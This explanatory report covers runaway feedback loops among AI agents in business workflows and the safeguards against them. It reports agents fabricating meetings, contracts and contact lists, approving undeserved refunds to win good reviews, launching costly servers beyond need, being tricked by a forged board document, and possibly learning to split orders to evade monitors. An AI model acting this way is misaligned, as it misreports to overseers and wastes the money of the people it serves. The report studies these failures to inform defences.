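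The possible loop between outreach agents and spam filters is slower. Whether the number of emails keeps growing depends on how strongly the filters respond to extra emails. Suppose a 10 per cent rise in emails cuts the share that gets through by 5 per cent. The agent sends about 5 per cent more to compensate, then 2.5 per cent more, and the total increase levels off at about 20 per cent. If the share falls by 12 per cent instead, each increase is larger than the last.

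An escalation between senders and filters is plausible, but Digital Applied's spam rates for AI-written and human emails don't establish it. Only records of how senders and filters reacted to each other over time would show it.

### Negotiators already at work

Some companies already use AI negotiators, including Walmart, which uses software from Pactum. PYMNTS's report on these negotiators is evidence that companies use them, but it doesn't establish how much money this saves or how the suppliers fare.

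Any savings figure depends on who calculated it and what they compared the price with. A vendor might compare the final price with the supplier's opening offer, which would count ordinary bargaining discounts as savings. A better test would randomly assign similar contracts to the agent or to human buyers and compare what the company eventually paid, including the cost of late or defective deliveries.

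Repeated negotiation makes the opening offer an even worse baseline for measuring savings. If a supplier learns that the agent always asks for 3 per cent off, it can quote $103 for goods it would otherwise have sold for $100. The agent then reports a 3 per cent saving every year, while the company pays the same price as before.

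## What has gone wrong in deployed systems?

Few companies have published a detailed account of how AI agents lost them money. The fullest account that involves buying and selling is of Project Vend, in which Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop for its staff. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, which runs the vending-machine simulation in which Sol broke its price agreement by a cent.

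### One agent and too many metal cubes

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop that a single AI agent ran for about a month in the first half of 2025. The shop had a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, searched the web for products, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. It saved notes because the shop's full history wouldn't fit into its context. Andon Labs restocked the shop and, without telling the agent, also acted as its wholesaler.

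The shop lost money, and the steepest drop came from metal cubes. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost, bought a lot of them and sold them for less than it had paid. This looks like a reinforcing loop through the customers, in which cheap cubes attracted requests, which led to more cubes. But the employees may have kept asking because they found it funny, whatever the price.

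When demand surges, an ordinary shop can raise its price, which curbs demand and forms a balancing loop. Claudius raised a price in response to demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It also did not accept an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online.

Discounts spread from one customer to the next. Claudius gave discount codes to employees who pressed it on Slack, then let many others use those discounts to bargain down prices it had already quoted. It also offered Anthropic employees 25 per cent off, even though one of them pointed out that they made up 99 per cent of its customers. On an item that costs the shop $8 and sells for $10, that discount turns a $2 profit into a 50-cent loss.

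Claudius agreed with the employee and announced that it would end the discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. The agent evidently no longer took the correction into account when customers asked for discounts, and Anthropic lists learning and memory among the main difficulties of this phase.

In one episode, the agent's own statements may have fed back into its later ones. On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent "Sarah" from Andon Labs. When a real Andon Labs employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning, it promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering products.

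The episode ended with another fabrication, a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never happened. According to Claudius's notes, it learned there that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave employees this explanation and then went back to running the shop. Each false claim was consistent with the previous ones, as one would expect if the agent treated its own messages as evidence. However, Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered, so feedback is only a plausible explanation.

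### The manager who approved refunds

The second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), describes a business with three agents. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and later on Sonnet 4.5. It could always see what it had paid for an item, and it could collect a customer's money before ordering. A new agent called Clothius designed and ordered T-shirts and other merchandise. Another, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. It set sales targets for Claudius and ruled on its financial decisions.

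The shop started to make money. It added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on. Anthropic doesn't give a total profit in its text, and it says the shop still couldn't reliably profit from even its most popular items.

The manager probably deserves little of the credit. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these give up the whole price rather than part of it. Anthropic doesn't report the sums, but the change could have cost money. For example, a shop that goes from 50 discounts of $2 and 5 refunds of $15 each week to 10 discounts and 15 refunds gives away $245 instead of $175. A manager who tracked only discounts would count this as a success, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

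Seymour Cash, the manager agent, refused more than 100 requests from Claudius, the shopkeeper agent, to be lenient with customers, but it approved about eight times as many. Anthropic attributes this to both agents running on the same model and sharing many of its blind spots.

In one case, the second agent added little as a check. An engineer asked to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree to 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound until another employee told them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts. Seymour Cash also made an arithmetic error in a message to Claudius. It reported sales of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, when the correct figure is $12,350.80. The error is trivial, but Claudius received it as a statement from its boss.

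Anthropic also let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try to trick the agents. Claudius received an official-looking document, apparently written by AI, which claimed that the company's board had suspended Seymour Cash's power to approve decisions. Claudius told Seymour Cash, who accepted the claim after the two agents discussed it. Everything in the machine then became free. This error cascade had only two steps, and a phone call to a board member at either step would have stopped it.

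Anthropic thinks making Claudius follow procedures was among the changes that helped most. The agent had to check both the price and the delivery time with its research tools before quoting either. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but the quotes became more realistic. Clothius also did well, perhaps because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

Nobody can tell how much each change contributed to the rise in profits, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools, the instructions and the number of agents over the same months. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have raised profits even if the agent had learned nothing.

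### Congratulations all night

The clearest feedback loop in the project occurred in messages between Claudius and Seymour Cash. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke up to find that the two had been chatting all night. In the published example, the agents said the session had lasted 12 hours and 47 minutes, by which time they had moved from business to "eternal transcendence". Seymour Cash declared an "ultimate final achievement", which Claudius confirmed at length in what it called its ultimate final response.

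This resembles the endless exchange of thanks described earlier, except that each agent answered enthusiasm with more enthusiasm. Anthropic compares the conversations to the "spiritual bliss attractor state", which it had described in an earlier report on Claude. An attractor is a state that a system tends to drift towards from many different starting points. If both agents run on models with the same tendency, neither is likely to steer the conversation back to snacks.

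Anthropic reports no harm from these conversations, and it eventually stopped them with firmer instructions. Such conversations could do more harm in a workflow that records them. The agents claimed to have written 27 notes on their "ultimate journey" and built an "infinite pipeline" of business across four continents. A purchasing agent that mistook such a note for a sales forecast might order a lot of stock.

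### From a fridge to a boutique

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a third phase, but Andon Labs has since opened a full-sized shop. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month. It gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, $100,000 and a corporate credit card, and told it to manage the shop and its two human employees. The founders say they want to learn where agents fail rather than build a chain of shops.

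Luna, the AI agent running a store in San Francisco, made buying mistakes early on. The main one was ordering too many candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes a seemingly random stock that included two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game and four copies of a book about mushrooms. It also reports that there were no price tags.

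A single bad decision could have left the shop with too many candles, so the surplus doesn't prove there was a feedback loop. It would be a loop if the shop sold mostly candles because it stocked mostly candles, and Luna then ordered more because of those sales. Nobody has published the order and sales records that would settle this.

The shop had lost about $13,000 by the time of Bloomberg's report, according to a Ukrainian summary, bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Luna estimated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. If that means sales, the estimate looks too low, because rent is $250 a day and one employee working eight hours at, say, $20 an hour costs another $160, which leaves $90 for stock. In September, t3n's *KI-Agentin als Chefin* (2026) reported that the shop was still losing money, though its employees were content.

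*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after it was reminded of the policy it had written and forgotten. Claudius similarly broke its promise to stop giving discounts. In both cases, a rule that should have been fed back to the agent as input was not, so the failure came from a missing balancing loop rather than a runaway one.

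### Two computing bills and a rumour

Most of the other documented cases concern the cost of running the agents. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, described the largest, in which an accounting agent got stuck repeating itself. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* reports that the agent made more than 15,000 calls to other software in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions.

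Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, adds that the agent worked for a global financial-services provider and was looking for discrepancies in its ledger. It came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to repair the record, using each failure as the starting point for the next attempt. This was a feedback loop, but it involved only one agent and no attacker.

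At that rate, the agent made more than four calls a second and spent over $800 a minute. Help Net Security doesn't say who or what stopped it. The case is anonymous, so outsiders can't independently check Mandiant's figures.

The second bill is better documented. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, from July 2026, retells a May incident that the network engineer Lan Tian had written up. Somebody gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and told it to scan DN42, a hobbyists' computer network, by a deadline. The agent decided that it needed five large servers with 48 processors each, plus supporting equipment. It then applied its set-up template repeatedly, creating another copy of the whole system each time.

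The owner found out a day later, when Amazon charged their card $6,531.30. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the scanning.

It is less clear here whether output returned as input. The copies accumulated, but InfoQ doesn't explain why the agent kept applying the template. The agent may have repeated the step because it didn't account for the servers it had already started, much as Beer Game players reorder because they ignore the beer that is on its way. Checking what was running before each attempt would have given the agent the information it needed to stop.

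Delays in Amazon's billing data made the problem worse. The data can be up to 24 hours old, and Amazon's budget alarms rely on it. A day at the accounting agent's rate of spending would have cost about $1.2 million. InfoQ pairs the DN42 case with a $14,000 bill at a three-person agency, but thieves ran up that bill using stolen access keys, so it isn't evidence about feedback.

Newsletters and blogs often repeat an unconfirmed story that a group of agents ran in a loop until it had cost $47,000, as in Rapidflow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming*. These retellings count as one story, and they don't establish the sum or the cause. DZone's *I Watched an AI Agent Fabricate $47,000 in Expenses* gives the same figure but is about invented expenses, so it isn't further evidence of the loop.

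### Extra cans and generous refunds

In early 2026, CNBC reported two cases closer to everyday manufacturing and sales. In one, a system at a drinks maker misread the company's new product labels and kept ordering more production. In the other, which came from IBM, an agent that handled refunds began to pursue good reviews.

In the drinks case, a balancing loop failed because the software could no longer measure the stock. Suppose a factory wants 10,000 cans in stock, makes 2,000 in each run, and has software that can't recognise the new label. After five runs the warehouse is full, but the record still shows zero, so the software orders a sixth. The surplus grows by 2,000 cans with each run, rather than multiplying like the price of the Amazon book, but it never stops growing because nothing the factory makes can reduce the shortage on the screen. A physical count would reveal the error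 at once.

The refund case is a reinforcing loop with a proxy target. A customer who gets an undeserved refund is likely to leave a good review, and an agent that treats good reviews as its goal then has a reason to approve the next undeserved refund. Much the same happened in Shao and colleagues' simulation of customer service. The real case makes their result a more credible warning to companies, but we can't tell from it how often this happens.

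Each story seems to involve only one system, and neither appears to have a public technical report. They illustrate well how a loop can start but are poor evidence of its size.

### How common are runaway sessions?

A survey by Cognizant (2026), an IT services company, suggests that overruns by AI agents are very common. It covered 250 managers responsible for cloud and AI spending at companies in the US, Britain and India with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Of these, 97 per cent said that an agent session had exceeded its expected cost or activity, and 36 per cent said that such sessions had materially affected their budget or operations. Only 32 per cent had loop breakers, which automatically stop an agent that keeps repeating itself.

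The 97 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes any company that has had even one such session. If one session in 1,000 runs over, a company that has run 5,000 sessions has a 99 per cent chance of having had at least one that did. Cognizant also uses "runaway" for an agent that fetches more data than it needs, which wastes money but needn't involve feedback.

The 36 per cent figure is more useful because it refers to consequences. It represents about 90 companies, and with random sampling error alone, the true share could be from about 30 to 42 per cent. The larger uncertainties are what the managers counted as material and whether people who agree to a survey about AI costs have had more trouble than others.

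Cognizant sells a product for controlling these costs, and it slightly overstates its survey results to promote that product. It says that 72 per cent of the companies had gone over budget on AI and that this correlates with runaway agents, though it admits that the correlation doesn't prove a cause. But only seven or eight companies in the sample had never had a runaway session, which is too small a comparison group for the survey to have much chance of detecting a correlation.

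The security company Cyera reviewed more than 7,200 reported AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* identifies 344 in which agents harmed a business, 188 of them without any outside attacker. Financial harm, which includes looping agents and their bills, makes up roughly 3 to 6 per cent of the 344. The range reflects a discrepancy in Cyera's figures, which show 10 such cases in a chart and 19 in the accompanying list. Deleted data and code account for far more of the incidents.

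The two sources don't necessarily conflict. A manager will report an embarrassing invoice in an anonymous survey but is unlikely to announce it publicly, while a deleted customer database is much harder to keep secret.

### How closely companies confine their agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which gathered evidence from people who build and operate agents, found that most deployed systems take only a few steps before a person intervenes. An agent supervised this way couldn't make 15,000 calls in an hour or talk to its manager overnight.

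Control seems looser in Cognizant's survey, where only 46 per cent of companies had defined when a person steps in for most of their workflows. The two findings cover different things, though. An agent may stop after a few steps because its task is short or its builder designed it that way, even if the company has no general policy.

Project Vend was more tightly confined than accounts of it suggest. In the first phase, Claudius's emails reached only Andon Labs, and in the second it still could not pay for anything without a person. Real suppliers therefore had little chance to adapt to its habits, for example by raising their prices once they noticed that it rarely bargained. Luna has a credit card and hires decorators by phone, so its shop is a fuller test of how outsiders adapt to an agent, but people at Andon Labs still legally employ the staff and handle personnel matters.

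If few agents have caused expensive loops in deployment, it is hard to tell whether the agents are stable or people interrupted them in time. Companies that loosen supervision because nothing has gone wrong are assuming that the agents are stable, but the supervision may have prevented the losses.

Frequent interruptions are good at catching feedback loops that cause a sudden burst of activity, but much worse at catching those that cause a slow drift, such as the shop's shrinking salad orders.

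### How far to trust the record

The table compares the cases that have the most detailed accounts.

| Case | Agents | Did output return as input? | Reported cost | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, cubes and discounts | One | Probably, through customers | A loss over about a month | New tools, models and instructions |
| Project Vend, overnight chats | Two | Yes, through messages | None reported | Firmer instructions |
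| Andon Market | One | Not shown | About $13,000 in the early months | Still making losses in September 2026 |
| Accounting agent | One | Yes, through failed attempts | About $50,000 | Not stated by Help Net Security |
| DN42 scan | One | Unclear | $6,531, later cut to $1,894 | The owner saw the card charge |

Only one of the five cases is clearly a loop between agents, and no one has reported that it cost anything. Concern about using several agents in procurement therefore still rests mainly on simulations such as the Beer Game, which isn't surprising when few companies have connected their agents. The $50,000 bill is evidence about the risks of unattended software rather than multi-agent workflows.

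In July 2026, many OpenAI agents acted together to break into the AI company Hugging Face. This was not a case of a feedback loop in procurement or lead generation, because the agents were taking a test of hacking skills and had no customers, stock or sales results to respond to.

Companies have reasons to keep their failures private, and those that publish them often have something to sell. Cyera sells security, Cognizant sells cost control, and Andon Labs's business is testing AI systems. Anthropic benefits too, since a shop that almost works helps promote Claude. Anthropic's account is still the most convincing of the group because it includes unflattering details, such as the finding that the added manager may have made things worse. But many of the shop's customers were trying to trick the agent, so the shop probably failed more often than it would have with ordinary customers.

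Successes are also reported selectively. The companies that report large savings from AI negotiators, or a sales team cut from ten people to one, chose to do so, while a company whose negotiator saved nothing has no reason to publicize it. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the reported successes and failures without knowing how many companies tried these systems and reported nothing.

The record also over-represents failures that are easy to measure, such as a cloud bill or a warehouse full of cans. When a lead-scoring agent stops calling a good group of customers, the company loses sales without knowing it, because no invoice or incident report records the loss.

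## Which safeguards keep these workflows stable, and at what cost?

In several of these cases, the loop ended only when somebody noticed its effects. A company can act earlier by changing how strongly its agents respond, how quickly results reach them, which agents can influence one another, what they measure, or what makes them stop. Each change has a drawback, usually lost sales, slower decisions or more work for staff.

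### Smaller adjustments

Order smoothing lowers an ordering agent's gain. Software moves each order only part of the way from last week's quantity to the one the agent proposes. With q for the actual order, q* for the proposal and a for the fraction of the gap that the software closes, the rule is

qₜ = qₜ₋₁ + a(q*ₜ − qₜ₋₁)

If the proposals vary independently from week to week, the variance of the orders is a/(2 − a) times that of the proposals. With a = 0.3, the orders have about 18 per cent of the proposals' variance.

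The drawback is that orders respond slowly to real changes in demand. If demand rises permanently from 100 units a week to 150 and the agent proposes 150 every week, the first smoothed order is 115 and the next is about 126. The shop will be about 117 units short by the time its orders catch up.

Smoothing can stabilize a loop that overcorrects, but it only slows the growth of deviations in a reinforcing loop. If the agent's proposal turns last week's deviation into g times that deviation, smoothing changes the gain from g to 1 + a(g − 1), where a is the weight given to the new proposal. With a = 0.3, an agent that overcorrects with g = −1.5 has a new gain of 0.25, and the swings die out. A reinforcing loop with g = 1.5 has a new gain of 1.15, so the deviation still grows, but it doubles in about five weeks instead of under two, which gives people more time to notice.

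A reinforcing loop therefore needs a cap as well. In the Beer Game, a spending cap lowered costs even though the agents kept the same ordering rule. Such a cap is more reliable as a hard limit that software enforces outside the model. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes a demonstration in which a customer with a $149 order tells a support agent to refund $10,000. A rule in the agent's prompt might fail because the customer's message can override it, and a model update can change how the agent responds to the rule. Google put a gateway between the agent and the refund system, and the gateway's fixed rules block the request before any money moves.

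The demonstration shows how to build a limit but not how well the limit works in a business. The limit wouldn't stop the refund agent that pursued good reviews, because each undeserved refund could stay within the value of the order. A hundred refunds of $149 would cost $14,900, so the company would also need a limit on the weekly total.

### Faster results or slower decisions

A company can shorten the delay in a loop by using an earlier record of the same event, such as a delivery scan instead of an invoice. Where no earlier record exists, the company can make the agent wait for results before acting again, but this also slows its response to real changes.

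Adding a delay can be a safeguard or a hazard. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) suggests a compulsory wait between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction in markets where many agents trade. The wait gives people time to react and slows the feedback. That makes sense for a reinforcing loop, which then repeats fewer times before someone notices it.

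In a balancing loop, the same wait can cause the swings it is supposed to prevent. Take an agent that corrects 60 per cent of each stock error using figures that are one period old. It is stable, because with that delay swings grow only if the agent corrects more than 100 per cent of the error. If an approval step then holds each correction for two more periods while the agent keeps proposing new ones, the total delay rises to three periods, the limit falls to about 45 per cent, and the swings grow. To avoid this, the agent should count the corrections still waiting for approval, or propose nothing new until they have taken effect.

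### Budget pacing, a controller that works

Online advertising has long relied on automatic feedback control. Budget pacing, for example, spreads a campaign's money over the day by comparing actual spending with a plan and adjusting bids. Meta's and Google's automated campaigns set bids and allocate budgets in real time, but according to Reid and colleagues they do not yet use language-model agents for this.

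A standard design for such a task is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

uₜ = K_P·eₜ + K_I·(e₁ + … + eₜ) + K_D·(eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

Here the error e is planned spending minus actual spending, and u is the change to the usual bid. The proportional term responds to the latest error, the integral term to the sum of the errors so far, and the derivative term to how fast the error is changing. Each of the three constants sets the strength of one term.

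Suppose a campaign's spending target is $100 an hour, and each one-cent change in the bid changes hourly spending by $2. One morning more people are online, and spending at the usual bid rises to $140. With K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.3, the controller changes the bid by 0.1 × (−40) + 0.3 × (−40), or −16 cents. Spending falls by $32 to $108 in the next hour. K_D is zero here because a derivative term would also react to random hourly variation.

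| Hour | No integral term | K_I = 0.3 | K_I = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $140 | $140 | $140 |
| 2 | $132 | $108 | $52 |
| 3 | $134 | $110 | $166 |
| 4 | $133 | $104 | $12 |
| 5 | $133 | $103 | $219 |

Without the integral term, spending stays at about $133 because the controller lowers the bid only while there is an error. Spending approaches the plan when the integral gain K_I is 0.3, but when K_I is 1 the controller overcorrects more each hour. The badly tuned safeguard then creates a runaway loop itself.

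An interruption can also make the controller overspend. If the advertisements stop appearing for five hours, the integral term accumulates $500 of missed spending. When the advertisements resume with normal traffic, the controller raises the bid by $1.60 and spends about $420 in the first hour. Engineers call this windup, and they prevent it by freezing the sum while the controller has no effect.

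Pacing works because spending data reach a platform within moments and the target is just a sum of money. Pacing controls the rate of spending but doesn't control what the money buys.

### Fewer connections between agents

A company might restrict what its agents share because one agent's error can spread to the others. AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, as Reid and colleagues recount, four of its agents were organising an event when o3 made up a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet looked for the list and created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed, and the group spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The group included models from different companies, so diversity alone didn't prevent the error from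 spreading.

Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it. In a stricter design, each agent keeps its own notes, and only records with an outside source, such as an invoice, enter the shared memory. The drawback is that a useful observation, such as a supplier becoming slow to answer, stays with one agent until someone confirms it.

Fixed message forms also help, because a blank field is easier to spot than a missing sentence. But a field's meaning can still be ambiguous. A "delivery date" could be the day the goods leave the supplier or the day they reach the buyer.

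An orchestrator reduces the number of connections and gives the company one place to check messages, but it can also send its own mistake to every agent. Suppose it reads sales of 50 cases of 12 bottles as 50 bottles. The forecasting, ordering and delivery agents all plan for 50 bottles instead of 600, and nothing looks wrong because their plans agree. The ordering agent could notice the error if it also received the original till records.

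### Measurements from outside the loop

Physical stock counts, bank payments and customer returns provide checks that don't depend on what an agent believes. A holdout group provides a similar check for leads. Checking everything this way would be expensive, and a small random sample is better at revealing widespread errors than isolated ones. If a shop has 2,000 products and staff count 20 at random each week, they have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one error that week when 5 per cent of the records are wrong. If only one record is wrong, the chance is 1 per cent. It makes sense to reserve some counts for the products whose orders have changed most.

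A second language model is a cheaper monitor, but its errors are not independent of the first model's. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of more than 350 models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. The paper recommends comparing a model's verdicts with people's judgements of the same cases, and repeating the comparison whenever the task, the agents or the judging model changes.

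Monitoring can create another feedback loop if the agents learn from the monitor's scores. An ordering agent that receives a bad score for large orders may learn to split them. The 2026 report therefore recommends keeping monitors' scores out of any signal used to train the agents.

### Why a spending alert is not a cap

Amazon's budget alarms couldn't have stopped the DN42 agent in time because billing data arrives late. Amazon's activity log records server launches within minutes. InfoQ recommends an alert for these log entries and a rule that stops agents from launching large servers. Unlike the alert, the rule doesn't depend on someone responding, because it blocks the launch.

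Purchasing has the same gap between action and invoice. A cap has to count what the company has already promised to pay, so the software should allow a new order of size r only if

C + r ≤ B

where B is the budget and C includes every order already placed, with or without an invoice. Suppose the weekly budget is $5,000, the invoices so far come to $1,000, and another $3,500 of orders have yet to be invoiced. An agent now wants to spend $1,500. A check against invoices would find a total of $2,500 and allow the order, but the real total is $6,000.

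The software must also reserve the money at the moment it approves an order. Otherwise two agents could each check the same remaining $500 and both spend it.

An agent can also act on an outdated cap. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a manager authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realises the mistake during the negotiation and lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. Checking again just before the purchase would have prevented this.

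### How a loop breaker works

A loop breaker could have stopped the accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill. A counter outside the model could trip the breaker after 50 failed attempts to repair the same record. At that agent's pace and about $3.33 a call, 50 attempts would take 12 seconds and cost $167.

The breaker then halts the agent by refusing its further calls. It must also stop any agents that the halted agent started, because they may otherwise carry on unsupervised. In a purchasing workflow, it must record which orders have already gone out, so that nobody sends them again after the restart.

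It then escalates the problem to a named person, along with the last few actions and the recurring error. That person finds and fixes the cause.

To reset the breaker, the person allows one trial call. Normal work resumes if the call succeeds, and the breaker trips again if it fails. A breaker that switches itself back on every ten minutes, without a trial call or a repair, would allow another 50 attempts each time and still cost about $1,000 an hour.

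A circuit breaker can trip too easily. If three failures are enough, a one-minute outage on a supplier's website could halt the day's orders until someone restarts them. The breaker's count also has to track the state of the work rather than the wording of messages, because an agent can repeat itself in new words.

Duplicate orders need a different remedy. If a supplier accepts an order but the confirmation gets lost, the agent may order again and the supplier may deliver twice. Giving the order a unique number and reusing it for every attempt prevents this, because the supplier's system can recognise the repeat and return the original confirmation. Ordinary software should assign the number before the first attempt, because an agent might create a new one for each retry, which the supplier would treat as a separate order.

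### A false rise in demand

These measures can work together in one purchasing workflow. Take a shop that sells and orders about 100 units of a product each week, and gives its ordering agent these rules:

| Rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Order cap | 200 units a week |
| Rate limit | One order a week |
| Permitted change | At most 20 units above last week's order |
| Approval threshold | A buyer approves any order above 140 |
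| Variance alarm | The buyer gets a warning if the variance of the last four orders exceeds 256 |

The alarm is set at four times the variance of weekly sales, which have a standard deviation of 8. The rate limit stops the agent from getting around the cap by placing several smaller orders. It also limits how often the loop can run, which could otherwise be every hour.

One week, an error in the sales data counts some purchases twice, so the shop's agent plans an order of 140 units. The supplier's agent treats the larger order as a sign of rising demand and warns of a shortage. The shop's agent responds by ordering more, and the excess in its planned order grows by a factor of 1.5 each week.

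| Week | Order without safeguards | Order with cap and change limit | Variance of last four orders, with cap and change limit | Order with all the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 120 | 75 | 120 |
| 2 | 160 | 130 | 169 | 130 |
| 3 | 190 | 145 | 267 | 100 |
| 4 | 235 | 165 | 288 | 100 |
| 5 | 303 | 185 | 430 | 100 |
| 6 | 404 | 200 | 430 | 100 |
| 7 | 556 | 200 | 206 | 100 |
| 8 | 783 | 200 | 42 | 100 |
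| Total surplus | 1,970 | 545 | | 50 |

With all the rules in place, the buyer receives the proposed order of 145 in week 3, compares it with the till records, finds the error and orders 100. If the buyer approves everything without checking, the cap and the change limit still reduce the surplus by almost three-quarters.

The variance alarm would also sound in week 3, but it would stop in week 7, when the order has been at its cap for two weeks and the shop is buying twice what it needs. A separate warning for orders that stay at the cap would catch this case.

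The alarm should go to a person rather than adjust the order itself. After three orders of 100 and one of 140, the variance of the last four orders is 300. If a monitor reacted by cutting the next order to 60, that variance would rise to 800 and prompt another correction.

The rules miss some errors. An order of 139 every week would never reach the buyer, even though it would add 39 surplus units each time. A limit on increases also doesn't catch orders that shrink, such as the earlier one for salads.

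The rules cost money when demand really grows. If it rises from 100 to 160, the change limit allows orders of 120, 140 and 160, which leaves the shop 60 units short even if the buyer approves the last one at once. At a profit of $4 a unit, the shop loses $240 in profit. If each surplus unit costs $2 to store or throw away, the rules save $3,840 when they stop the false rise. On these figures, the rules are worthwhile unless real rises are more than 16 times as common as false ones.

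That comparison assumes nobody would have noticed the false rise for eight weeks. If a manager had stopped it after four, the surplus without safeguards would have been 325 units and the saving would have fallen to $550. At that saving, the rules lose money once there are more than about two real rises for each false one. The cap causes a similar problem before a holiday, when it might block 60 of the 260 units customers want. A buyer could raise the limits for that week, provided the old ones return automatically afterwards.

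### Approvers who stop reading

An approval threshold works only if the buyer has time to think. If agents send a buyer 400 orders in an eight-hour day, the buyer can spend at most 72 seconds on each, on average. If the threshold lets 95% of them through automatically, the buyer has up to 24 minutes for each of the remaining 20. A higher threshold can therefore catch more errors than a lower one, though more small errors will go unseen.

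Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and tracking how long reviewers spend on a decision and how often they overrule the agents. If the queue grows beyond that limit, the company should slow the agents down or add reviewers. Reid and colleagues also suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people, who may otherwise lose the skill they need to judge an agent's work.

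A company can test its reviewers by adding known bad orders to the queue and making sure the software cancels any they approve. Small tests give only a rough measure of how well reviewers do. At the 95 per cent confidence level, a reviewer who catches all 20 bad orders in a test could still be missing up to 14 per cent of such orders.

The information shown to the buyer also matters. Tenable (2025), a security company, summarises a warning that agents can persuade people to approve mistakes by giving polished, confident explanations. In the example above, the agent could explain an order of 145 by citing two shortage warnings that the supplier really sent. The till records would be more useful to the buyer than this explanation.

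### Testing in stages

In a 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend testing in four stages. A company starts with simplified simulations, then uses a sandbox, which is a realistic but isolated copy of the workflow. Next, it runs a small pilot with extra supervision, and finally it moves to full use with monitoring. Each stage should confirm the results of the previous one, and the company should investigate any disagreement before continuing.

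Simulations leave out much of the real world, so the report suggests multiplying the failure rate p from a simulation by a safety factor n. If 2 per cent of simulated runs end in a runaway and n is 3, the company should plan for 6 per cent. Choosing n requires judgement, and less realistic simulations need larger values.

The rule does not work when a simulation produces no failures, because three times zero is zero. After 50 runs without a failure, the true rate in the simulation could still be about 6 per cent, and a cautious company would multiply that figure by three. Rare failures can also take many runs to occur by chance, so it is quicker to introduce faults deliberately, for example by sending the workflow a false sales figure, a late stock report or two contradictory delivery dates, and check whether the error grows.

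A successful pilot can be misleading because the extra supervision may hide problems that appear once people supervise less. A company could check for such problems by gradually reducing supervision during the pilot.

Reid and colleagues point out that changing an agent's prompt or giving it a new tool effectively creates a different agent. If a self-optimising agent rewrites its prompt every night, last month's tests no longer cover the agent in use. Keeping the prompt fixed between tests solves this but slows improvement. Hard limits are easier to maintain, because a short automated test can check after every change that the software still blocks a $10,000 refund.

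### What official guidance recommends

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says on its page for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that it commissioned the report from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. Solomon (2026), in *When AI agents interact*, presents the report as research from the Australian AI Safety Institute. It is not government policy, and according to the report, its publication doesn't commit the government to any course of action.

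Its main contribution is to sort safeguards by who can apply them. A company can cap, monitor and switch off its own agents. When its agents deal with a supplier's, some safeguards, such as shared definitions, a period in which either side can cancel, or joint tests, require the two firms to agree. On the open internet, the company may have nobody to make an agreement with.

Unlike a single buyer or seller, a marketplace can watch all the sellers' prices and suspend trading when they move together suspiciously. However, a rise in packaging costs would also move prices together, and sellers that raised their prices slowly might escape notice. For circuit breakers that protect shared resources, Reid and colleagues advise keeping the trigger secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below it.

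Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, IMDA, released its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The official announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, describes four areas: limiting agents' powers in advance, requiring human approval at significant points, applying technical controls throughout an agent's use, and informing users. The legal-news site Mondaq adds that the framework calls for regular audits and real-time monitoring because people tend to trust automated systems too much.

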